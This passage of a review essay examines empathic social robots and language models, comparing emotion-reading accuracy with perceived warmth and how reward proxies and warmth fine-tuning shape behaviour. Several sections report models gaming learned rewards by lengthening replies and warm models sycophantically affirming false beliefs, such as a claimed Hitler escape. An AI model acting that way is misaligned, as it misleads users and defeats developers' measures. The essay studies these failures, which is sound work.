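Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating emotional intelligence, memory architecture, and gestures*, reported a much more positive result. Three groups of 15 students learnt about the trial of Socrates from a robot that only talked, one that also gestured, or one that gestured and used a profile of the student to personalise its replies. The third group got the most quiz questions right, finished fastest (6.3 minutes on average, against 8.3 for the first group) and reported the highest engagement.

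The students' impressions and their learning rose together in this study, but it can't show that one caused the other. Each step added something that could help by itself, and a robot that points and adjusts its pace may simply explain things better. The researchers also combined several measurements into an engagement score, but that score can't be used to predict learning because it includes the quiz results that measured learning.

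None of the studies in this group checked the robot's reading of emotions against the learners' own reports. If the empathic Nao did lead to better discussions, the reason may have been that it judged the group's mood accurately, but it may also have been its voice or gaze.

### Reading what a learner knows or feels

A tutor can respond to what a learner knows as well as to what they feel. Knowledge is much easier to assess, since every answer is either right or wrong. de Winter and colleagues cite six studies in which robots that adapted to students' performance taught better than robots that didn't. In one of them, Baxter, Ashurst and colleagues (2017) placed robots in a school as learning companions. Children learnt more of an unfamiliar subject from a robot that personalised its behaviour, and there was some evidence that they also accepted it more readily. The robot personalised its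 movements and wording as well as how well it played, so accuracy about the child's level was only part of the difference.

*Consistent guidance, happier learners*, from Science of Intelligence, describes a study in which Helene Ackermann and colleagues had 120 people learn vocabulary from the robot Pepper under several teaching approaches. The results suggested that a predictable robot may be better than one that adapts to the individual. Learners who can't tell why the robot changed its behaviour may find the change confusing, even if there was a good reason for it.

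The study that came closest to measuring accuracy, impressions and learning together used an on-screen tutor rather than a robot. Kar, Böss and colleagues (2025), in *MathBuddy*, had 30 people use a mathematics tutor with and without emotion recognition. The software used each person's text and face together to label their emotion as positive, neutral or negative. It encouraged people who seemed unhappy and challenged people who seemed happy. Participants took a test before and after, filled in a questionnaire about the tutor, and later corrected any emotion labels they thought were wrong.

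Participants were generally more satisfied with the emotion-aware version of the tutor. Its labels matched the participants' corrected labels 60% of the time. It recognised 98% of the messages they marked as negative, but only 41% of the positive messages and 15% of the neutral ones. These figures imply that it labelled roughly five out of six messages as negative, and that a tutor that always guessed "negative" would have been right about half the time.

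The emotion-aware tutor was therefore only slightly better than a constant guess, and it must have encouraged people most of the time regardless of how they felt. The participants' higher satisfaction could easily have come from the extra encouragement. They also saw the tutor's labels before correcting them, which may have made them more likely to agree. Most of them belonged to the university that built the tutor, so politeness may also have influenced their answers.

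In their main results, Kar and colleagues compare satisfaction and facial expressions between the two versions, but not test scores. A larger version of this experiment that included those scores and calculated accuracy for each person could directly test whether accuracy or satisfaction predicts learning. It would also need a yoked control to rule out the effect of extra encouragement.

### What would count as success in coaching and care

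The findings on learning may not apply to robots that coach people or keep them company. De Winter and colleagues excluded studies of wellbeing and of people with dementia, and remembering a list of words is very different from feeling less depressed.

For a robot wellbeing coach, a good outcome would be a fall in symptoms of depression or anxiety that lasts for weeks after the sessions end. Users usually report their own symptoms, so an evaluator should also use a measure less open to a halo effect, such as sleep recorded by a wristband or attendance at work.

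The closest evidence comes from robots that teach children social and emotional skills. An experiment in Chicago classrooms, described by UChicago News in *To teach social-emotional skills, does a robot need to pretend to be human?*, compared two kinds of robot that talked about topics such as empathy and conflict. One behaved like a friendly classmate with invented feelings and a backstory, and the other spoke factually. Wright, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fictional vs. Factual Robot Tutor Dialogue Can Shape Child Social-Emotional Learning*, concluded that a robot's emotional disclosures may be unnecessary for this kind of learning and might hinder it.

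Designers often give robots invented feelings to make them seem empathic. The adaptive Nao that talked to students about exams and caffeine also expressed such feelings, but it was no more persuasive than the neutral one. Coaching depends on people acting on advice, so a robot coach that only seems more empathic may not get better results.

For a companion robot, good outcomes might include less loneliness, better sleep or fewer episodes of agitation, as recorded by care staff who don't know which robot the person had. Enjoying the robot's company also matters, particularly to someone with advanced dementia who may have few other pleasures, but it should be recorded separately. A woman who becomes fond of her robot and stops going to her lunch club might report feeling less lonely while she loses contact with her friends.

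Developers of companion robots often also want to know whether people will want to talk to the robot again. In *Affective and Conversational Predictors of Re-Engagement in Human–Robot Interactions* (Kang, Freitas and colleagues, 2025), 68 students talked for about six minutes to Nadine, a humanoid robot that runs on a language model. Afterwards, the students found Nadine more pleasant and approachable and less creepy than before, but these changes did not independently predict whether they wanted to talk to it again. The best predictor was how interesting they found the conversation (standardised weight 0.60), followed by how natural it seemed (0.31).

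A robot may not need to seem warmer to attract repeat visits, as long as it is good company. This evidence comes from students in a university lobby, who gave every rating themselves and reported only an intention to return. Isolated older people might care much more about warmth.

### How far the human evidence carries over

None of these robot studies compared how well accuracy about users' feelings and perceived empathy predict the same independent outcome. Research on human therapists offers partial evidence. Clients' ratings of their therapists' empathy correlated with psychotherapy outcomes at 0.32, and therapists' accuracy correlated with them at 0.08, but there are reasons to expect different figures for robots.

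Perceived empathy may correlate less strongly with good outcomes for robots than for therapists. Clients usually know a therapist for weeks or months, while most of the robot studies lasted less than an hour. Clients also have reason to believe that the therapist could have been indifferent but chose to care. A user may rate a robot highly for sympathy because it performed well, but still feel just as alone with the problem. The results on teaching also suggest a weaker correlation, since children who bonded with a robot or saw it as a friend did not reliably learn more.

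Accuracy may matter more with robots than with therapists. Trained therapists probably all understand their clients reasonably well, and a quality that hardly varies can't correlate strongly with anything. Robots vary much more. A robot that labels nearly everybody as unhappy and one that can tell when a particular person has cheered up differ more in accuracy than most pairs of therapists do, so accuracy has more room to affect the outcome.

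The problems with ratings should be almost the same for robots, because people still give the ratings. Perceived empathy could therefore correlate well with benefit even if making a robot warmer wouldn't help anyone.

The human and robot findings are most consistent about when accuracy is useful. Therapists' accuracy was linked to better-rated sessions mainly when they used suitable techniques, and robot tutors that adapted to students' mistakes could give them different exercises. Before paying for a more accurate emotion classifier, an evaluator can list the states it detects and how the robot will respond to each. If the robot will respond to all of them in the same way, better accuracy can't improve the outcome.

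## What a robot learns from the reward it is given

A robot that acts sensibly on its inferences can still become less accurate if its developers keep training it on the wrong feedback. Many researchers train social robots by *reinforcement learning*, in which a system tries different actions and comes to prefer those that earn more *reward*, a number that the designer defines. No sensor can directly detect whether a robot has understood or helped someone, so most rewards are *proxies*, quantities that developers measure in place of the one they want. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (Akalin and Loutfi, 2020) surveys the proxies that researchers have tried with physical robots, including smiles, laughter, button presses, completed tasks and learning gains.

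### What each kind of feedback costs

Feedback that reflects warmth is usually much easier to collect than feedback that reflects accuracy. A camera can pick up smiles in every conversation without extra effort from the user, which Akalin and Loutfi count as an advantage of social signals. A rating takes the user a few seconds, but people give feedback less often as they get bored, and they praise more than they criticise.

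To check accuracy, the developer needs the user's own report of what she felt. In *A Reinforcement Learning Based Cognitive Empathy Framework for Social Robots*, Bagheri, Roesler and colleagues (2020) rejected asking users because it interrupts the interaction, and relied on software that reads faces. Video-cued recall would take far longer than a question. If 1,400 visitors to a robot in a shopping mall each spent ten minutes reviewing a recording, collecting their reports would take over 230 hours.

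| Feedback | Cost to the user | What can raise it without better accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Smiles and laughter | None | Jokes, a cheerful manner, errors in face-reading |
| Talking time or number of turns | None | Novelty, slow replies, misunderstandings |
| A rating after the visit | A few seconds | Warmth, politeness towards the developers |
| Success at a task | None, if the software can score it | Easier tasks, giving away the answer |
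| The user's report, compared with the robot's log | An interruption, or a review of a recording | Guessing what a typical person feels |

Signals that a robot collects without asking for a rating can be a poor guide even to what people like. In *Personalizing Activity Selection in Assistive Social Robots* (Maroto-Gómez, Malfaz and colleagues, 2024), 24 students used Mini, a desktop robot that offered photos, videos and music, for an average of nearly three hours each over several sessions. One group rated every activity from 0 to 5. For a second group, the robot calculated the score from behaviour, giving two points if the user had chosen the activity, two if they let it finish, and one if it lasted about as long as usual. For a third group, the robot asked for a rating about half the time and averaged it with the behavioural score.

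The researchers compared what the robot had learned with preferences the students had reported before the experiment. The correlation was 0.57 when the robot learned from ratings, 0.18 when it learned from behaviour and 0.81 when it learned from both. The ranking is uncertain with only eight people in each group, but the behavioural score was clearly flawed, because an activity the robot had chosen could never earn more than 3 points out of 5, however much the user enjoyed it.

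### Where the pressure comes from

*Optimisation pressure* is the tendency of training, tuning or product selection to favour whatever raises the chosen measure. In *online learning*, the robot changes its own behaviour while people use it. It can adapt within days and learn different habits for different users, and engineers may never review the individual changes.

Engineers also tune robots between versions, for example by rewriting a language model's instructions, trying a new voice, or retraining the software on saved conversations. *Towards an Adaptive Social Game-Playing Robot* (2025) takes the last approach so that the robot can learn how to respond to emotions without trying out bad responses on people. But if nobody asked the users in the saved conversations what they felt, engineers can't later reward the robot for judging those feelings accurately.

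Product selection needs no learning algorithm. A company may build ten prototypes, keep the one with the best ratings and base the next generation on it. Customers add to this selection when they buy the robots with the best reviews. A robot whose software never changes can therefore still have been strongly selected for high ratings.

### Goodhart's law

In the 1970s, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical relationships tend to break down when policymakers rely on them for control. *Goodhart's law* suggests that a measure that predicts accuracy well among ordinary robots may stop doing so among robots selected for scoring highly on it. How far the relationship breaks down depends on what besides accuracy raises the score.

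A simple model makes this concrete. Suppose that users' ratings depend on a robot's accuracy and on its expressive warmth, meaning how warm its manner is regardless of what it infers:

rating = 0.3 × accuracy + 0.9 × expressive warmth + noise

Accuracy and warmth are standardised, so each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across all robots. The noise has a variance of 0.10, and all the variables follow a normal distribution. The weights are assumptions that represent users who respond mostly to manner. A developer could estimate the actual weights with the two-by-two experiment.

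If accuracy and warmth are independent, the variance of the ratings is 0.3² + 0.9² + 0.10, which is exactly 1. The top 1% of a normal distribution averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. To find how accurate and how warm the best-rated 1% of robots are, multiply this figure by each quality's correlation with ratings:

- Accuracy: 0.3 × 2.67 = 0.80 standard deviations above the mean
- Warmth: 0.9 × 2.67 = 2.40 standard deviations above the mean

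Selecting on ratings has improved both accuracy and warmth, but it has improved warmth three times as much. A company that selected the top 1% on a perfect accuracy test would have improved accuracy by 2.67 standard deviations.

Selecting the best-rated robots also makes the ratings less informative about accuracy. The correlation between ratings and accuracy is 0.30 across all robots but only about 0.10 within the best-rated 1%, because those robots' ratings are so similar.

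The result is worse if warm robots tend to be less accurate. Let ρ be the correlation between accuracy and warmth across all robots. Then:

average accuracy of the top 1% = 2.67 × (0.3 + 0.9ρ) ÷ √(1 + 0.54ρ)

The square root is the standard deviation of the ratings, which now depends on ρ.

| Correlation between accuracy and warmth (ρ) | Accuracy of the top 1% | Warmth of the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
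| 0.5 | 1.77 | 2.48 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 2.40 |
| −1/3 | 0 | 2.35 |
| −0.5 | −0.47 | 2.34 |

When accuracy and warmth correlate at −0.5, the robots with the best ratings are about half a standard deviation less accurate than average. Less strict selection has a smaller effect in the same direction. If a company keeps the best-rated of ten prototypes, that robot's expected accuracy is 0.27 standard deviations below the mean at this correlation, compared with 0.46 above it if the two qualities are independent.

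The turning point comes where 0.3 + 0.9ρ = 0, so ρ = −1/3. At that correlation, a robot one standard deviation more accurate than average gains 0.3 rating points for its accuracy but loses 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3 points because it is, on average, a third of a standard deviation less warm. Ratings therefore no longer predict accuracy. For other weights, the turning point is minus the weight on accuracy divided by the weight on warmth, so the more users respond to warmth, the weaker the negative correlation needed for selecting on ratings to reduce accuracy.

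Several things could produce a negative correlation between empathic accuracy and perceived warmth. A robot that takes longer to analyse what someone said may infer more but seem less attentive. A team with a fixed budget may have to choose between better microphones and a more expressive face. Asking "Did I get that right?" can correct a misreading but may annoy people. Constant reassurance pleases them and requires no inference. Training a language model to sound warmer may also change how accurate its answers are.

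The correlation between warmth and accuracy can also change as developers improve their robots. Among early prototypes it may well be positive, because skilled teams build robots that are both warmer and more accurate. At a correlation of 0.5, ratings would correlate with accuracy at 0.67, and a developer could reasonably treat them as a good proxy. But once developers have made the easy improvements, further gains in warmth may reduce accuracy. They could not tell from the early correlation that higher ratings had begun to mean worse inferences.

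Estimating the correlation from only the shortlisted robots would also mislead a team. Even if accuracy and warmth are independent across all robots, they correlate at about −0.49 within the best-rated 1%, because a robot with mediocre accuracy has to be exceptionally warm to be rated that highly.

### One robot with three rewards

Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026), in *What you reward is what you learn*, tested how the choice of reward affects a robot in public. They placed Sota, a childlike humanoid robot 28 centimetres tall, beside the floor maps of a Japanese shopping mall for 12 days. It used a language model to give directions and chat with visitors, and had over 1,400 encounters. The researchers varied how fast it spoke (slow, normal or fast) and how much it said (concise or detailed), which gave six settings.

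The robot learned which setting to use through *Thompson sampling*. For each setting, its software kept a probability distribution for the chance of success, based on the successes and failures so far. Before each encounter, the software drew a random value from each of the six distributions and used the setting with the highest value. It then updated that setting's distribution with the result. A setting with few trials has a wide distribution, so it sometimes produces the highest value and is tried again. As results accumulate, the software uses the successful settings more often.

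Song and colleagues ran this procedure separately with three definitions of success:

- The visitor rated their satisfaction at 6 or 7 out of 7.
- The conversation ended properly, with thanks or a goodbye.
- The visitor and the robot each spoke at least twice.

The researchers set the success threshold at 6 because visitors in their earlier field studies had rated robots so generously that a threshold of 5 would have counted most encounters as successes. For the other two rewards, three of the researchers watched a live video feed and voted on each encounter, which required nothing from visitors but took a lot of staff time.

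Each reward had about 480 encounters. The table gives the share that succeeded, with the number of encounters in brackets.

| Speech setting | High rating | Proper closing | Two or more turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, concise | 41% (44) | 33% (96) | 60% (198) |
| Slow, detailed | 49% (39) | 0% (9) | 25% (8) |
| Normal, concise | 63% (98) | 39% (148) | 56% (99) |
| Normal, detailed | 61% (240) | 36% (105) | 50% (18) |
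| Fast, concise | 38% (16) | 39% (114) | 44% (27) |
| Fast, detailed | 56% (43) | 0% (8) | 60% (117) |

When rewarded for ratings, the robot mostly spoke at normal speed, and used the detailed version in half of all encounters. When rewarded for closings, it most often spoke concisely at normal speed, though three other settings did nearly as well. When rewarded for turns, it mostly gave either slow, concise answers or fast, detailed ones. Song and colleagues suggest that short answers let people finish and leave, while a fast, detailed answer gives them more to respond to. They conclude that the definition of the reward fundamentally changes what a robot learns.

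The researchers' additional data make that conclusion less certain. Each reward was tested in a separate run with different visitors, so some of the differences may come from the visitors rather than the reward. The researchers also ran 450 encounters with randomly chosen settings, and appear to have scored every one on all three measures. In these encounters, the two fast settings ranked first and second on every measure. The fast, concise setting, which had the worst success rate when the robot learned from ratings, earned high ratings 74% of the time. Most of the random encounters took place on holidays, when the mall had different visitors, so they don't show which settings were best on weekdays. But they are the only data in which the same people provided all three measures, and the measures largely agreed.

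The learning procedure could also have exaggerated the effect of early bad luck, because Thompson sampling finds a good setting efficiently but collects little data on settings that do poorly at first. Under the closing reward, the two settings with no successes had each failed all five initial trials, and the software then tried them only four and three more times. In the random run, the fast, detailed setting led to a proper closing 47% of the time.

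None of the three rewards measured warmth or accuracy directly. A satisfied visitor may have thought Sota was kind, or may just have found the right shop. The experiment therefore doesn't show that learning from ratings makes a robot warmer or less accurate. Researchers could test this directly by repeating the experiment with sympathetic and neutral wording as the settings and asking a random sample of visitors what they had felt.

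### When the robot's own reading sets the reward

Robots that learned to be empathic or engaging have often calculated their rewards from their own estimates of the user's state. An early example is the iCat, which played chess with children and adapted its supportive behaviour. According to Akalin and Loutfi, its reward was the change in the estimated probability that the child was in a positive mood after the robot offered support. The software estimated mood from smiles, gaze and the state of the game.

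This reward seems closer to an outcome than a satisfaction rating is, since the aim was to make the child feel better, but it depended on the robot's estimate of the child's mood. If the software counted a polite smile as happiness, the robot would learn to elicit polite smiles from children. Bagheri and colleagues report that the learning version had no significant advantage over a version with fixed empathic behaviour. The iCat's developers thought that the sessions might have been too short for children to notice the robot adapting, and that they had measured the reward at the wrong time.

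Bagheri and colleagues used a similar reward with Pepper. In their experiment, 28 adults played a memory game in which they repeated a growing list of objects. Software classified the player's expression as angry, sad, happy or surprised, and Pepper chose a comment that echoed the emotion, motivated the player, distracted them or tried to relieve their distress. Pepper then read the player's face again and received a reward of +1 if they looked happy, surprised or neutral, and −1 if they looked angry or sad.

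Players already looked happy or surprised in 512 of the 639 cases in which the software detected an emotion. In those cases, the robot could earn its reward with any comment that didn't spoil the mood. The software detected sadness only 13 times, too few for the robot to learn how to respond. Most of the reward therefore came from situations in which empathy was easiest, and the robot had little practice responding to sad users, who would need empathy most.

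The same software read the face before and after each comment, so a consistent error would affect both the robot's choice and its reward. If the woman in the kitchen smiled to hide her shame, the robot would classify her as happy, echo her happiness and probably receive +1 when she kept smiling. That reward would make it more likely to repeat the mistake. Bagheri and colleagues acknowledge that misread faces can corrupt the reward.

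The players' answers suggest that they enjoyed the game more than they felt understood. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave an average of 4.5 to the statement that Pepper made them participate more, but only 3.3 to "Pepper knew when I was upset". The second rating may be low because few players got upset. People who played in the second half of the study, after the robot had done most of its learning, rated it significantly higher for emotional security, engagement and sociability. This is some evidence that the learning worked, although the researchers didn't assign people to the halves at random. Overall, the ratings were similar to those for an earlier robot with fixed rules.

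Del Duchetto and Hanheide (2022), in *Learning on the Job*, applied the idea for longer and in a public place. Their robot, Lindsey, guided visitors around an archaeology gallery in Lincoln, England. In an earlier analysis, visitors had completed only about 18% of its tours. For eight weeks, Lindsey learned what order to show exhibits in and when to add information. A model estimated visitors' engagement from the robot's camera about once a second, on a scale from 0 to 1. The software averaged these estimates over each action, classed the average as low, medium or high, and gave the robot a random reward from that band.

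Visitors saw 22.8% more exhibits per tour than before, and the completion rate rose by over 30%. Both figures fell back when the researchers restored the original tours for two weeks, which is fairly good evidence that the new behaviour kept people on the tour longer.

However, the camera detected less engagement during the learning period than before or after it. Del Duchetto and Hanheide suggest that face masks may have confused the software. This is plausible, since England's mask rules ended at about the time the robot returned to its original tours. But the reward could have produced the same pattern without masks. Every action added to the reward, even when visitors looked bored, so a longer tour could receive more in total while engaging people less at each stop. For example, 23% more stops with 10% less engagement at each would raise the total by about 11%. Dividing the total by the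 number of actions would remove this incentive, but a robot could then score well by ending the tour as soon as people's attention dropped.

### When a reward favours accuracy

A reward can favour accuracy if misreading the user makes the task fail. For example, the robot that coached people through logic problems helped them far more by being accurate than by being warm in the invented results. If it were rewarded for the number of problems solved, nearly all the pressure would be towards accuracy. In the selection model, this is like swapping the two weights. The best-scoring 1% would then be 2.40 standard deviations above the mean in accuracy, or 2.34 if accuracy and warmth correlated at −0.5.

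A robot bartender described by Akalin and Loutfi had a reward of this kind. For each customer, it was:

reward = 350 × served − 2 × waiting − being served − social penalties

Each of the first three terms is 1 or 0. "Waiting" is 1 when a customer is ready to order but the robot is not dealing with them. The social penalties cover lapses such as turning to someone else while a customer is still talking. To earn the 350 points quickly, the robot has to recognise who wants a drink. The trained version detected customers' engagement faster than a version with hand-written rules, but was less stable.

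Developers can also reward correct predictions directly. In another study in the survey, Pepper tried to get people to shake its hand, and one part of the software predicted whether the person would make eye contact, smile or shake hands next. The robot earned 1 point when all three predictions were right and lost 0.1 when all were wrong. A camera can check such predictions in every encounter without asking the person anything. But these predictions don't cover what people feel, and a robot could raise its score by making people easier to predict, for instance by standing still and predicting that nobody will shake its hand.

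Task rewards have similar loopholes. A coach that earns points for solved problems may learn to give away the answers. In a memory game with the robot head Furhat, the researchers subtracted a penalty for each action, so the robot earned most by giving an effective hint with a low penalty. The robot therefore benefits from noticing where the player is looking and whether they need help. But if all users need help at the same point, the robot can earn the reward through stereotype accuracy alone.

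Even a well-designed task reward improves only the inferences that the task requires. The bartender's reward would help it recognise a customer who wanted to order, but not one who was drinking alone because he was miserable.

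## What training for warmth does to language models

Many social robots now get their words from a language model, as the Nao, Misty II, Temi and Nadine did in recent experiments. If a developer trains that model to sound warmer, any side effects will show up in what the robot says. Most research on those side effects uses text alone, so it can't show how a face, voice or body would change people's reactions. But it does test the words the robot would read aloud.

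### Warmer models make more factual errors

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, made warmer versions of five language models. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies with more empathy, validation and informal language, telling it to keep the meaning and facts unchanged. They then *fine-tuned* the five models on the rewritten replies, which means they trained the finished models a little further. Human raters confirmed that the resulting models sounded warmer.

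The original and warm models answered questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models were wrong 4% to 35% of the time, depending on the test. On average, the warm models were 7.43 percentage points more likely to be wrong. The increase was largest for medicine (8.6 points) and smallest for general knowledge (4.9 points).

The researchers also added remarks to the questions, such as a comment that the user was feeling down or a wrong guess at the answer. Some of these remarks widened the gap between the warm and original models:

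| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 |
| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.24 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a user's false belief, a form of *sycophancy* (agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy). In an example from the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, a user asked whether Hitler escaped to Argentina in 1945. The original model replied that he had killed himself in Berlin. The warm model replied that the question was an "intriguing piece of history" and that declassified documents supported the escape.

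In their abstract, Ibrahim and colleagues report a much larger increase in warm models' error rates, of 10 to 30 points. They don't explain in the main text how they arrived at this range, and it can't describe the average increase, which was below 10 points on all four tests. It probably refers to particular models under the harder conditions. In a chart of results by model, the axis extends to a loss of 25 points for Qwen-32b but only 6 for GPT-4o. A better estimate for a typical model in the study is about 7 extra points on plain questions and about 12 when the user is sad or mistaken.

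### Is the warmth to blame?

Fine-tuning can damage a model regardless of the tone of the training examples. To check for this, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so the training process alone didn't cause the warm models' errors. Simply instructing a model to be warm also tended to reduce accuracy, but less strongly and less consistently.

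Shi, Mehreen and colleagues argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) that Ibrahim and colleagues' study also needed a control group of models trained on the same conversations without any change in tone. They ran this comparison on three models, using 15,870 conversations from the same source. The models trained on unaltered replies lost about as much accuracy as those trained on warm ones. On the four tests from the original study, the models trained on warm replies did better in seven of the 12 comparisons, worse in four and equally well in one. Shi and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to the mismatch between long, chatty training conversations and short factual questions.

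The results from Shi and colleagues show that fine-tuning can cause errors without changing a model's tone, but they don't explain why the cold models did not show the same increase in errors. Shi and colleagues used nearly ten times as many conversations and mostly different models, so general damage from fine-tuning may have hidden a smaller effect of warmth.

A second experiment by the same team supports that explanation. They fine-tuned the models on 4,803 examples chosen to resemble the tests, which removed much of the general damage. Training on uniformly warm replies still lowered all three models' honesty scores by 9 to 23 points. The honesty test checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true. When the training examples were warm only for emotional support and direct or professional elsewhere, the change ranged from a loss of 8 points to a gain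 of 20. The test has only 125 questions, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

Shi and colleagues also used reinforcement learning with a reward for empathy, which made the model more empathic but weakened its factual recall and honesty. Their title therefore overstates the case that empathy is not to blame. A robot can reasonably use a comforting tone when someone is upset and a plain one when she asks how many tablets to take, but she may well express distress and ask about the tablets in the same sentence.

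### From facts to feelings

Neither team asked the models to infer what a person felt. A model could get worse at answering medical questions but stay just as good at recognising shame, or even get better at it. Also, unlike facts, feelings are usually best known by the user herself, so agreeing with her about them is often correct.

The findings are most likely to carry over when an accurate inference requires doubting what the user says. If the woman whose manager corrected her tells the robot that she is just tired, a model that avoids contradicting users will probably talk about rest. If she adds that her manager obviously wants her gone, it may agree with that too. She might then feel understood by a robot that has missed her shame and strengthened a belief she has little evidence for.

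A direct test would give the original and warm versions of a model the same recorded conversations and compare each version's estimates with the speakers' own reports. The comparison with the original is essential because ordinary language models already overestimated how comfortable older adults felt talking to a robot.

Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, measured sycophancy separately from how a model responds to feelings. A simulated user talked to each of eight widely used models for ten turns and kept pushing for agreement. Another language model then scored whether the tested model had given in without good reason, and whether it had acknowledged the user's feelings and choices without ignoring, exaggerating or inventing anything. For example, if a user believes that the earth is flat and has just been humiliated for saying so, a good reply corrects the belief and sympathises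 with the humiliation.

The models were often sycophantic and rarely cold. An instruction to put accuracy first made them less sycophantic but colder, so a developer who tracked only sycophancy would have seen an improvement. The researchers favoured scenarios in which another model failed, so the failure rates are probably higher than in everyday use. The score for acknowledging feelings depends on what the simulated user writes, so it can't measure whether a model notices feelings that someone hides.

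### How a template can seem understanding

People tend to rate language models' sympathetic replies highly even when the models have had no special training. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, collected replies to 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. Replies from three language models received average empathy ratings of 4.14 to 4.20, compared with 3.71 for replies by human writers with a background in psychology. The raters had not written the posts, and nobody checked whether the replies were right about what the posters felt.

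The researchers labelled the phrases in each reply with ten tactics, such as giving advice or sharing a similar experience. The models restated the person's problem in at least 97% of replies, validated their feelings in at least 90% and gave advice in at least 89%. They asked a question in only 1% to 11%.

The models also tended to use these tactics in the same order. After an optional expression of sympathy, a model restated the problem and validated the feelings, then alternated advice and information with more restating and reassurance. This template fitted 83% to 90% of the models' replies and 40% of the human ones. In a second set of 1,000 posts, it fitted 60% to 83% of replies from newer models and only 6% of popular comments by Reddit users. Most of those commenters talked about their own experiences, which the template leaves out, so the 6% may reflect how people comment on Reddit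 more than how people respond in general.

For the woman in the kitchen, the template might produce something like: "I'm so sorry. Having your figures corrected in front of the whole team sounds really painful, and it makes sense that you're upset. Maybe do something kind for yourself tonight." The restatement is correct because it repeats what she said. The validation and the advice would suit almost any bad day. But seeing that the part about her figures is right may convince her that the robot has understood the rest.

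The template may still comfort her, and its advice may be sensible. But in studies that counted therapists' reflections, which also restate what a client has said, the number of reflections had almost no relationship with outcomes. The shortage of questions is a more practical problem for a robot, because asking is the easiest way to find out that it has misread someone. The models might ask more questions in a conversation than in a single reply to a post.

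A robot may also benefit less from the template than these ratings suggest. People rate the same reply as less empathic when they believe an AI wrote it, and a robot's user is unlikely to forget that she is talking to a machine. Gueorguieva and colleagues also expect people to notice the pattern after several conversations, and someone who lives with a robot would have many.

### Rewarding a simulated user's mood

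Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to comfort simulated users. Another language model played each user, working from a description of a personality, a situation, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After every reply, it updated an emotion score from 0 to 100 and gave a reason for the change. The reward for a conversation was:

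reward = final emotion score ÷ 100

This reward measures the simulated user's reaction, so it favours understanding only if that user responds better to being understood than to being reassured. The user's hidden intention is meant to ensure this. For example, if the simulation works, a user who secretly wants to hear that she is still good at her job should be happier with a reply that recognises her worry than with one that suggests going to bed early.

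On a test with the same kind of simulated user, the best version's average score rose from 13.3 to 79.2, and the share of conversations that ended very badly fell from 76% to 9%. However, models trained to reply immediately tended to settle on safe phrases such as "I'm here for you". The model did better when Wang and colleagues made it write out its reasoning about the user before each reply. It used what they call "deep empathy" about eight times as often as at the start of training, and a language-model judge rated it well above the original at identifying what users needed.

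This is some evidence that an empathy reward can improve attention to the individual, but the category of deep empathy includes restating the problem and agreeing with the user as well as working out a hidden intention. Praise also became more common. The researchers did check that the model wasn't raising its score just by writing longer replies.

They also tried training with more reserved users, who revealed less of their feelings and were harder to satisfy. The resulting models did worse, even when tested on equally reserved users (44.7 against 59.6 for the versions that reasoned first). A model that rarely satisfies users gets little information about how to improve. Training with reserved people may therefore not be enough to teach a robot to infer their feelings, even though they are the people with whom it would most need that skill.

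It is also unclear how far the improvement extends beyond this kind of simulation. Huang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, retested the RLVER model with three newer language models as judges. On the original test it scored 47, 53 and 65, compared with 9, 8 and 32 for the untrained model. On a different test of emotional intelligence, it did about as well as the untrained model under all three judges. On a third test, which follows a simulated user through a whole conversation, it did better under only one judge.

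### Learned judges and their loopholes

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Echo-N1*, object to having one model both play the user and score the replies. They trained a separate language model, called a *reward model*, to do the scoring. It infers from the conversation what kind of support the user wants, then judges whether a new reply suits the user better than a reference reply. The model in training receives a reward of 1 if the new reply is better and 0 otherwise.

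This comes closer to checking understanding, because a kind reply can fail if it is wrong for the particular user. The people who annotated the conversations also checked the analyses used to train the judge. During reinforcement learning, however, the judge worked from the same text as the model it scored, so both could misread a user in the same way.

The team saw models game their rewards. One reward model, which gave each reply a numerical score, picked the better of two replies 98% of the time on a test set. But longer replies scored higher, and a model trained with it soon began lengthening its replies until they reached the limit. The better replies in the reward model's training data had usually been longer. Another reward, for sounding human, at first scored replies without considering the rest of the conversation, and the replies became natural-sounding but illogical.

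Zhang and colleagues responded in several ways:

- They showed the judge the conversation as well as the reply.
- They compared each reply with a reference answer.
- They replaced fine-grained scores with a yes or no.
- They trained the judge to reason soundly as well as to reach the right verdict.

With the numerical reward model, comparing replies with a reference only delayed the runaway growth in reply length, from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000. The judge that reasoned about the user was much harder to exploit.

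The finished Echo-N1 model succeeded in 14 of 30 simulated conversations, compared with none for its starting model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had helped to write the training replies and also judged these conversations, so the result may partly reflect Gemini's biases. Echo-N1 did worse than its starting model on a test of skills such as remembering earlier parts of a conversation (35% against 45%). Fine-tuning caused this loss, and the reinforcement learning that followed recovered some of it.

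A reward can also penalise the template directly. *Empathy-R1* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model to prefer a counsellor's reply to a particular question over stock sentences, replies with mismatched emotions, and replies written to somebody else. That last comparison resembles the accuracy check that pairs a robot's inferences with the wrong users. But the reward depends on the similarity the model computes between the question and the answer, so a reply that repeats the question might still score well. Human evaluators ranked the finished model's replies first 44.3% of the time, ahead of several other models.

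### Rubrics that change during a conversation

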